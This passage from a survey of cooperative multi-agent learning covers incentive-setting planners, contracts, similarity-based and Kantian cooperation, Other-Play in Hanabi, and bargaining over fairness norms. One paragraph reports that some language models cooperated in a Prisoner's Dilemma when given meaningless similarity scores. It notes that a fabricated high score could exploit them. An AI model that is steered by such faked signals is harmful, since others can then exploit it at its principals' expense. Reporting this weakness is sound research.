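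Two papers from 2025 reduce what the mediator has to know. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show that a mediator can use payments to discover the payoffs of no-regret learners, to any desired accuracy, in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game. Huang, Thoma and colleagues, in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, train a steering strategy that uses the history of play as evidence of how the agents learn.

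### Planners that learn which incentives to set

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a planning agent learns which rewards and punishments to give the players. It observes their actions and tries to maximise their total payoff, not counting the incentives it adds. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because the planner's incentives affect that total only by changing what the players learn.

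Baumann therefore has the planner look one step ahead, much as a LOLA agent does. If Δθᵢ is player i's next gradient step, the total payoff V will change by approximately

Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂V/∂θᵢ.

The planner's payments influence each Δθᵢ, so the planner adjusts the payments to increase this sum. In effect, it learns to pay players for changing their behaviour in ways that raise the total.

Baumann tested the planner with two policy-gradient learners that each started with a 25 per cent probability of cooperating. In all three games, each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs, after 4,000 episodes without a planner, after 4,000 with one, and after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

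| | No planner | With planner | Planner switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

A temporary intervention was enough in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the other two games, at least one player gained by defecting once the planner stopped intervening. Continued intervention required little additional reward or punishment, however, because the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which it seldom has to do when defection is rare.

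Baumann also tried a planner that could only move rewards between the players. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2 per cent in the stag hunt. The standard deviation in the stag hunt was 45.3 points, consistent with seven runs succeeding almost completely and three failing. The transfer from hare hunter to stag hunter described above shows that redistribution can work in such a game, so the failures may be due to how the planner learned.

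The planner's information mattered more. The main results use exact values for the players' expected payoffs. With estimates from sampled play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2 per cent in Chicken, and the average payment per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31. In the Coin Game, five training runs of 250,000 episodes produced only partial cooperation, and one player in one run did much worse than if both had picked up every coin. The planner also had access to the players' internal parameters, which an outside regulator or platform might not have.

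### Agents that reward one another

Agents can also reward each other, instead of leaving this to a planner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, proposed LIO, a method in which each agent learns both how to act and how much to reward the others for their actions. An agent adjusts the rewards it gives by working out how they will change the recipient's next update and how that change will affect the giver's own payoff.

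"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" tests its method, LIO, in a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1 point. A selfish learner has no reason to pull the lever unless its partner offers it slightly more than 1 point, which still leaves the partner with almost 9. LIO agents learned to make such offers.

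An agent can stop making these voluntary payments at any time. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign binding contracts instead. One agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards under stated conditions, and the rule takes effect if the others accept.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the contract could require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. A player then earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (2 rather than 1). Both players prefer to sign because they expect to earn 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it, and neither has to pay as long as both cooperate.

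Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the whole situation and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total payoff. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.) But the total payoff does not measure how the agents divide it. The agent that proposes the contract could add a signing fee of 1.9. The other agent would still accept, because it would get 1.1 instead of 1, and the proposer would get 4.9. If each designer insists on its own agent's contract, the agents may sign nothing and get 1 each.

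### Who pays, and who can be exploited

Changing rewards is easiest when a single designer builds all the agents. Wolpert and Tumer note that such a designer controls the agents' whole "psychology" and so doesn't need auctions or similar devices to make them reveal their preferences honestly. Rewards during training are also only numbers, so the designer can raise them without spending money.

Payments to somebody else's agent cost real money, and they work only if that agent's objective includes them. Its designer could leave them out or train the agent to collect them. If the insurance for a lone stag hunter were 6, two agents could take turns hunting stag alone and average 4.5 each, more than the 4 they would get by hunting stag together. Agents with vanishing regret would not do this, because each would earn more by always hunting stag if the other's moves stayed the same. Agents that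 plan over a whole course of learning might take turns in this way.

Whoever controls the payments also chooses which equilibrium to steer the learners towards. Zhang and colleagues' mediator can have any objective, and in one of their proofs the objective is to minimise the players' welfare. In Chicken, a mediator working for one driver could steer both drivers to the equilibrium that favours that driver.

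Prosocial objectives need no outside money, but they can expose an agent to exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with λ above 1/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. If both designers build such agents, each agent gets 3. If only one does, the selfish agent learns to defect and gets 4, while the prosocial agent gets 0. Two selfish agents get 1 each. The designers therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma too, since each does better by building a selfish agent whatever the other builds.

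The stag hunt is safer, as long as the selfish partner can learn. Even so, Peysakhovich and Lerer generally prefer a λ of at most 1. Such an agent gives up payoff only when its partner gains at least as much.

Baumann suggests making λ depend on the partner. The agent would estimate its partner's λ from the partner's actions or from its own rewards, then adopt the same value or a slightly higher one. Two agents that reached a λ above 1/3 would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the agent would defect against a selfish partner. Baumann did not test this rule, and he expects λ to be hard to estimate because an agent that misunderstands its environment may mistake a cooperative partner for a selfish one.

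## Learning to cooperate with similar agents

A prosocial agent cooperates because it values its partner's payoff. A selfish agent may also have a reason to cooperate, because its partner could be running the same software. Developers can copy a program exactly, and many users choose agents built on the same few models, so a learner may meet a partner whose choices match its own.

### Playing against a copy

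Suppose two copies of a program that never randomises play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. They make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. An agent that knows this seems to have good reason to cooperate even if it cares only about its own payoff.

Standard game theory still recommends defection, because defection dominates when the partner's choice is held fixed while the agent compares its options. Causal decision theory supports this reasoning, because it recommends the action with the best effects and ignores any correlation with the partner's choice that the action does not cause. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, so the agent's own choice counts as evidence about its partner's.

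*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) extends the evidential argument to agents that are similar but not identical. Let b be the probability that the partner would make the same switch if the agent changed its strategy. A strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if, when every player uses it, no player expects to gain by switching after taking b into account. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and the best strategy that all the players could share when b is 1.

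If both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one that switches to cooperation expects 3b instead of 1, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when b exceeds 1/3. Above that value, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defection expects less than 3. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter that switches to stag expects 4b instead of 3, so hunting hare together stops being an equilibrium when b exceeds 3/4. But these results assume evidential reasoning. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any b.

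### The two-box objection to regret

No-regret learners also end up defecting against a copy, because regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed. Oesterheld criticises this way of comparing actions in the interview with Filan. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a predictor has filled. An agent repeatedly chooses a left or a right box. Before each choice, the environment works out the agent's probability of choosing left, puts $1 million in each box for every percentage point, and adds one more dollar to the right box.

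An agent that always chooses left gets $100 million a round but has a regret of $1, because the right box holds a dollar more. An agent that always chooses right gets $1 a round and has no regret. A no-regret learner must therefore learn to choose right, even though it earns almost $100 million less a round.

The regret calculation holds the contents of the boxes fixed, even though they depend on the agent's own probabilities. The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p and an average regret of p. Raising p therefore increases both payoff and regret.

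Oesterheld admits that the two-box example is far-fetched, but he finds regret an unconvincing foundation for game theory because other players in games do try to predict an agent and respond to it. He also dislikes that regret relies on randomness the environment cannot predict. If the environment could always put the money in the box the agent was not about to choose, no learner could avoid regret.

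### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion that does not refer to the rewards of options the agent did not take. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then observes the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. To satisfy the criterion, the agent has to meet two conditions.

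- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, up to that budget. The agent follows the highest bidder. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that the agent can test it again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

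Suppose the agent in the two-box problem does not randomise. Whenever it tests a hypothesis that recommends left and predicts a reward of $100 million, it receives that reward. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least $100 million, and the agent can earn that much only by choosing left.

Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each considers only its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents' play can come arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives each agent an average reward above 1, the most it can guarantee itself with a single action. These mixtures include constant cooperation, but also some that are mostly defection, so the criterion does not select a good outcome.

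The proof also uses a setup in which the partner defects in exactly the rounds when an agent tests defection. If the partner cooperated in those rounds, a hypothesis that recommended defection and predicted a reward of nearly 4 would be correct, and the agent could not keep rejecting it. Two agents that use the auction independently are therefore not guaranteed to cooperate.

### Designers who submit similar policies

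*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies the designers' choice instead of the agents'. Two designers each submit a policy for playing a game once. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures, possibly with noise, how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator could supply this number.

In the simplest version, each designer chooses only a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the reported difference is at or below that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate.

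Suppose one designer lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent defects when the noise exceeds 0.8, or 20 per cent of the time. The partner defects when the noise exceeds 0.9, or 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the designer gains 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 from the partner's, so it is worse off.

More generally, let mutual cooperation pay G, mutual defection 1, lone defection G + 1 and lone cooperation 0. Lowering the threshold slightly, by δ, gains 2δ and costs Gδ. If the noise is uniform between 0 and ε and G is at least 2, the thresholds are in equilibrium in exactly two cases:

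- both are equal, above 0 and no higher than ε;
- both are 0 or lower, so the agents always defect.

This is a Nash equilibrium between designers, and it does not require anyone to accept evidential decision theory. The designers still have to choose among many equilibria. If both thresholds are half of ε, for example, the agents cooperate only half the time.

The measure of difference affects which outcomes are possible. If it can be any function of the two policies, it can support lopsided outcomes, such as one agent always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues rule these out for symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. They assume that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest when the policies are copies, and reveals little when it is high. Any equilibrium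 that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates then gives both designers the same payoff, because a designer who received less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

### Training networks to recognise similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also tests whether neural networks can find such equilibria in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. Each action in this game is a function, and an agent cooperates more the closer its function is to a particular target function. Each agent receives −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

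The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs starting from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A random opponent does not reward similarity, so the best response to it is to defect.

In a second experiment, each network first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Each learned to cooperate when the reported difference was low and to defect as the difference rose. When the pretrained networks then played each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

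The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Pretraining may also make a network too willing to cooperate with a partner that differs from it in important ways, because learning to tell copies from random networks does not teach it to recognise a trained defector.

### Kant-Q

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the idea of identical play into Q-learning. Its agents look for a Kantian equilibrium, the economist John Roemer's concept of a policy that each agent would most like everyone to follow.

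Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of everyone choosing action a in situation s. After a round, it observes its own reward r, the next situation s′ and whether all the agents chose the same action. If they did, it replaces its estimate with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The agent updates its value estimates only after rounds in which both players chose the same action. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns that cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. A naive Q-learner also counts the rounds in which it exploited its partner, which raises its estimate of the value of defection.

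In a symmetric game where all agents observe the same situation, the matching rounds form an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this to prove that the agents' estimates converge with probability one to the same values if the agents keep updating every estimate and α shrinks suitably. The actions with the highest estimates then form a Kantian equilibrium. But if several actions tie for best, the agents may keep choosing different ones.

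Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in all five runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while naive Q-learners defected. A second test used a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests up to 50 tons of fish, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity of 20 tons per agent. Agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month without depleting it. The table shows how many of 12 months the lake lasted and the average catch per agent.

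| Learning scheme | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 months, 120 tons | 12 months, 120 tons |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 months, 50 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Naive Q-learning | 1 month, 20 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Q-learning on the average reward, 10% exploration | 12 months, 113 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |

Under shared exploration, the agents start with the same random seed and try the same actions at the same time. Without it, they rarely all try the same action together. Suppose five agents each explore half the time, choosing among eight catch sizes. If none of them currently prefers a given size, all five will try it together only about once in a million rounds.

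When agents share a seed, their actions match in every training round, so a naive Q-learner using that seed would make exactly the same updates as Kant-Q. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the shared seed only to Kant-Q. The fishery results are therefore better evidence for correlated exploration than for the new update rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a fairer test of the update rule because the agents explored independently.

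### Games that need different roles

In an asymmetric game, players may have different actions or value the same joint action differently, so "everyone does the same" no longer identifies a sensible policy. Roemer defines versions of Kantian equilibrium in which all players change their strategies by the same amount or factor, but Kant-Q does not yet cover these versions.

Copies can have trouble in symmetric games too. In a one-round version of Escape Room, one agent has to pull the lever while the other leaves. If copies choose independently with the same probability, they do best by pulling the lever 45 per cent of the time, which gives each an average payoff of about 2. They would average 4.5 if they could divide the roles. Kant-Q considers only policies that do not randomise, so under it both agents would go to a closed door and get 0.

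### Noisy and faked similarity

Noise can undermine cooperation between similar agents, but the shape of its distribution matters more than its size. With uniform noise, full cooperation is possible however wide the range. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution centred on zero and G is 2, agents with equal thresholds defect at least half the time in every equilibrium, even if the noise is tiny. A higher shared threshold would not be an equilibrium, because a designer could lower its own agent's threshold and increase that agent's defections by more than twice as much as the partner's.

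The similarity score also has to measure how similarly the agents approach the game at hand. Oesterheld told Filan that two programs could share 99 per cent of their code and differ only in the part that decides whether to cooperate.

Language models do not reliably make this distinction. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models similarity scores in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six went from always defecting at a score of 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100. The researchers then told five of the models that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the scores were high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded the scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, at a score of 100. Someone might therefore be able to exploit some models by fabricating a high score to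 make them cooperate.

### Replacing a copy with a defector

A Kantian equilibrium is the best policy for everyone to share, but it isn't necessarily an equilibrium between designers who can choose different policies. Suppose two Kant-Q agents have learned to cooperate, and one designer replaces its agent with a program that always defects. That designer's payoff rises from 3 to 4, while the other's falls to 0.

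Further learning does not protect the remaining Kant-Q agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values cooperation at 30 and defection at 28. The defector never cooperates, so the agent never updates its value for cooperation. When the agent tries defection, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so its value for defection stays the same. It therefore continues to prefer cooperation. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the other agents are Kantian and switch to a best response if they are not.

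The threshold policies already protect against this replacement. If both designers start with a threshold of 1 and one switches to an agent that always defects (a threshold of 0), the reported difference rises above 1. The partner then defects too, and the designer who switched gets 1 instead of 3. This protection depends on an honest signal, because a defector that could report a difference of 0 would still get 4.

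## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far played with copies of themselves or with partners they had trained with. But companies whose agents negotiate with each other will usually have trained them separately, and a high self-play score does not show how well those agents will do together. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which they run the same learning scheme several times with different random seeds and pair agents from different runs.

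Cross-play matters most when a game has several good equilibria. Two agents that learned to hunt stag in separate runs will also hunt stag together. But if, in separate runs, one pair of cars learns to drive on the left and another learns to drive on the right, both pairs do perfectly in self-play while a mixed pair crashes.

### Conventions that only training partners share

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together learn to choose one of the nine, because those give the highest reward. Since nothing distinguishes the nine, separate training runs settle on different ones, and two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average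 score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but successful self-play training never selects it.

Hu and colleagues' learning rule, Other-Play, makes use of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected payoff when the agents use policies π¹ and π². Self-play training maximises J(π¹, π²), while Other-Play maximises

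E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled version of the game. If the agents try to meet at one of the nine equal levers, the relabelling scatters their choices and they average 1/9. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so there they still get 0.9.

Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is also an equilibrium between designers, meaning that if one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in this argument, because incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1.8 for either of two identical levers and 0.9 for a third.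 If both choose between the identical levers, they match half the time and average 0.9, the same as if both chose the third. But if one Other-Play agent chooses one of the identical levers and the other chooses the third, they get nothing.

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the resulting method is optimal when designers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for actions and observations. They also point out that this research was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, and conclude that the formal problem does not capture the real one.

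People often solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out because of shared background. For example, two friends who have lost each other might both go to a famous landmark. In his AXRP podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan complained that game theory does not seem to model focal points. Other-Play uses only the structure of the game, not focal points.

### Hanabi with other agents and with people

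Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must build a stack in rank order for each of five colours, and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The highest possible score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player during training.

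The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each combination of methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. The table shows their average scores.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
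|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods performed almost identically in self-play. In cross-play, the plain SAD agents nearly always failed because they had learned private codes. For example, one agent gave a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run understood it as "play your second card".

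Other-Play shuffles the colours, which removes codes that depend on a particular colour but not a code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". One agent learned that code. Cross-play scores also fell when the networks were more complex, because they learned more varied strategies. Hu and colleagues tried training with a population of partners and training agents to reason about one another's reasoning, but neither produced high cross-play scores.

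They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier research. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3. For comparison, a hand-coded agent that other researchers had designed to play with people averaged about 15.

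The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so scoring well with agents trained the same way does not guarantee scoring well with people. Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary for playing well with strangers. The experiment was small and included no expert players. Because Hanabi players share a single score, it also did not test conflicts over which good outcome to choose.

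### Disagreement about what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with such a conflict. It calls a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-efficient equilibria and the players' designers disagree about which is best. Its basic example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

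In the symmetric version, the players get 3 and 2 at the Bach concert, 2 and 3 at the Stravinsky concert, and nothing if they go to different ones. They can average 2.5 each by tossing a coin that both can see and using the result to choose the concert. This is the best solution by every impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which, but the asymmetric version is harder.

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
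|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach is better by total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky is better by the payoff of the worst-off player (2 against 1). Tossing a coin is best by a third standard, the product of the two players' expected payoffs, which is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for either concert alone. Stastny and colleagues call such standards welfare functions, and use the term normative disagreement for cases where designers train their agents on inconsistent ones.

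Welfare functions do rule out some equilibria. No impartial welfare function would pick payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, for example. But each of the remaining candidate functions has drawbacks. Ranking equilibria by total payoff gives results that depend on the units of measurement, as noted earlier. Ranking them by the product of the payoffs avoids this problem, but an improvement in the available payoffs can then leave a player worse off.

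Suppose that the row player's designer trains for total payoff and the column player's designer trains for the payoff of the worst-off player. Both standards are defensible, but the row player learns to always go to Bach and the column player to always go to Stravinsky, so both get 0 in every round. The row player would have got 2 by switching to Stravinsky, and the column player would have got 1 by switching to Bach.

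Agreeing on the standard may not be enough. Two designers who both want to maximise the product could each train agents to alternate between the concerts. If one agent starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, they will never attend the same concert.

### From self-play to cross-play in bargaining problems

Stastny and colleagues compared two games that each have one obvious form of cooperation, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, with two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first was a repeated version of the game in the table above. The second was a new Coin Game in which both players have to step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. There are also "disagreement coins", which only the player of the matching colour can take. The players get the highest total payoff by always collecting the cooperation coins. Under a welfare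 function that penalises inequality, the less favoured player sometimes takes a disagreement coin instead.

They trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit for tat adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich. Like Clifton and Riché's agents, the tit-for-tat agent had separate policies for cooperating and for punishing defection. Its cooperative policy maximised one of two welfare functions, total payoff or total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. A pair scored 0 if cooperation failed and 1 if it reached the best outcome under either welfare function, so no pair lost points for preferring one reasonable welfare function to the other.

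In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually still cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but separate runs of the repeated concert game still reached different efficient outcomes. Agents from those runs failed to coordinate with each other.

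The self-play results make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Stastny and colleagues chose the settings that did best in self-play and discarded some unsuccessful runs. These included runs of the concert game that were supposed to maximise total payoff but ended at the more equal outcome. But this selection should not have caused the gap between agents with the same welfare function and agents with different ones, because it applied to both groups.

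### Agents that can switch norms

The tit-for-tat agents had no good response to a partner with a different standard. In the concert game, they did not treat the difference as defection, but they had no other way to adjust to it. In the new Coin Game, they sometimes mistook it for defection and punished the partner. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one.

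1. It starts by following one welfare function from its set.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set.
3. If its partner seems to be defecting, it punishes as before.

In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the new Coin Game, an agent that accepted only total payoff scored 0.82 with a partner of the same kind and 0.12 with one that accepted only the inequality-averse function. The score rose to 0.69 when the partner accepted both. It also mattered which player accepted which function. When the two agents that scored 0.12 together swapped places, they scored 0.92. Presumably coordination fails when the less favoured player is the inequality-averse one, because it then takes coins that its partner thinks it should leave, and the partner treats this as defection.

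Flexible agents are easier to exploit because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Suppose each designer in the concert game chooses between a flexible agent and one that always goes to the designer's preferred concert. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. If we ignore the few rounds they need to find each other, the designers' expected payoffs are as follows.

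| | Column agent is flexible | Column agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does better with a stubborn agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, so the designers are playing Chicken, as they were when choosing whether to build Stone's bullies.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. Suppose two norms each correspond to an equilibrium, and an agent follows one while its partner follows the other. The agent cannot earn more than it would by adopting its partner's norm, because otherwise the partner's norm would not be an equilibrium. Designers can make agents that do better than this against each other only by giving up equilibrium, which makes the agents exploitable. The agents can earn much less than this limit if both punish departures permanently,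 as grim trigger and the lopsided schedule did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Like Clifton and Riché's method, this one assumes that agents know each other's rewards. Designers also have to list the welfare functions in advance and program the rule for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to adopt. They leave open how agents should deal with disagreements about facts rather than fairness.

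### Coordinating on beliefs

In the blog post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) argues that developers who want a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, the goal of learning tit-for-tat, have to coordinate on both an equilibrium and their agents' priors. Priors are the beliefs that agents start with about facts they cannot observe, such as another agent's payoffs or capabilities, and agents with different priors may disagree about these facts.

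An example with a threat shows why priors matter. One agent demands resources from another and threatens serious harm if the target refuses. The target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 3 by giving in and 10 if it suffers the harm. It should give in if it thinks the probability of commitment is above 0.3.

If the threatener believes that the target puts this probability at 0.5, it expects the target to give in, so it commits to the threat. But if the target's estimate is 0.2, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. A shared prior prevents this outcome, although it does not always prevent extortion. If both estimated 0.2, the threatener would not make the threat, but if both estimated 0.5, it would make the threat and the target would give in.

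Clifton suggests that developers could coordinate by building a single agent together, by agreeing on a complete set of agents that are in a good equilibrium, or by agreeing only on procedures for choosing equilibria and priors in high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would work poorly, because the target in the example would understate its estimate. Clifton instead suggests agreeing in advance on a measure of how well beliefs fit the data that all the agents have observed, and adopting the beliefs that fit best.

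A commenter on the post objected that developers who could coordinate their agents' priors and equilibria exactly could deploy one agent instead of two. The commenter preferred to describe the problem as an agent not knowing who its partner is, with the choice of equilibria and priors as only one part of it. Solutions that rely on optimal agents might also fail with the agents we actually get.

Another commenter replied that having many agents is better in some ways because it avoids a single point of failure and doesn't concentrate power in one developer. Developers may also be able to agree on only some of the situations their agents could meet, so agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate. Clifton had already written in the post that it is unclear how likely developers are to build one agent together, so solutions that require less cooperation are worth having.

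The objection is strongest against full coordination, because two developers who can agree on everything their agents will do gain little from keeping the agents separate, apart from the resilience and division of power mentioned in the reply. The objection is weaker against an agreement limited to procedures for dangerous encounters, which rivals might accept even if they would never build an agent together.

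### Learning the conventions of an existing population

A lone designer may be unable to agree on anything with the designers of the other agents, but can still watch how those agents play with one another. Loftin and colleagues used their handshake example to show that outsiders can fail to cooperate with a population whose conventions they do not know. They also work out how much such observation helps.

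They measure success by altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's payoff falls short of what it would get in its least favourable Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. They count an equilibrium as Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better for both players. Their method requires that members of the population have low regret against any opponent, and that any two of them do about as well together as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

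Loftin and colleagues show that neither property is enough by itself. If the members have low regret but do not cooperate well with each other, their games may all end badly, and a newcomer may not learn how to reach good outcomes even from unlimited records of those games. If they cooperate well but do not have low regret against outsiders, they may punish a single wrong move forever, so the newcomer has to imitate them perfectly. With N actions per player, the first k rounds can go N²ᵏ ways, so a ten-round handshake with two actions can take more than a million forms.

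When the population has both properties, a newcomer can use a strategy that Loftin and colleagues call imitate-then-commit.

1. It studies records of games between members of the population, including each player's payoffs.
2. It imitates a member for the opening rounds, until average play is close to an efficient equilibrium.
3. It then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best response gives the partner about as much as it has been getting, or more.

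A partner with low regret will earn nearly as much as its best response would, so the newcomer no longer has to imitate anyone. This saves an enormous amount of data. Loftin and colleagues bound the error in imitating the first m rounds by

N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ |Θ| m² log(K)/K,

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| is the number of different payoff tables a player might have. With two actions and two possible payoff tables, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 36 million recorded games if the newcomer has to imitate five rounds. Imitating all of a 100-round game would take more than 10⁶⁰ by the same formula. These are amounts of data that are certain to be enough, and a newcomer may need far fewer in practice. But five rounds may also be too short for the members of a population to settle on an efficient equilibrium.

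The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, not the newcomer's. Loftin and colleagues expect that in most practical cooperation tasks a newcomer will do well when its partner does, but a bargaining problem could be an exception. In the concert game, a newcomer that plays as the column player and always goes to Bach has no altruistic regret because its partner gets 4, but the newcomer gets only 1.

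## Experiments with language-model agents

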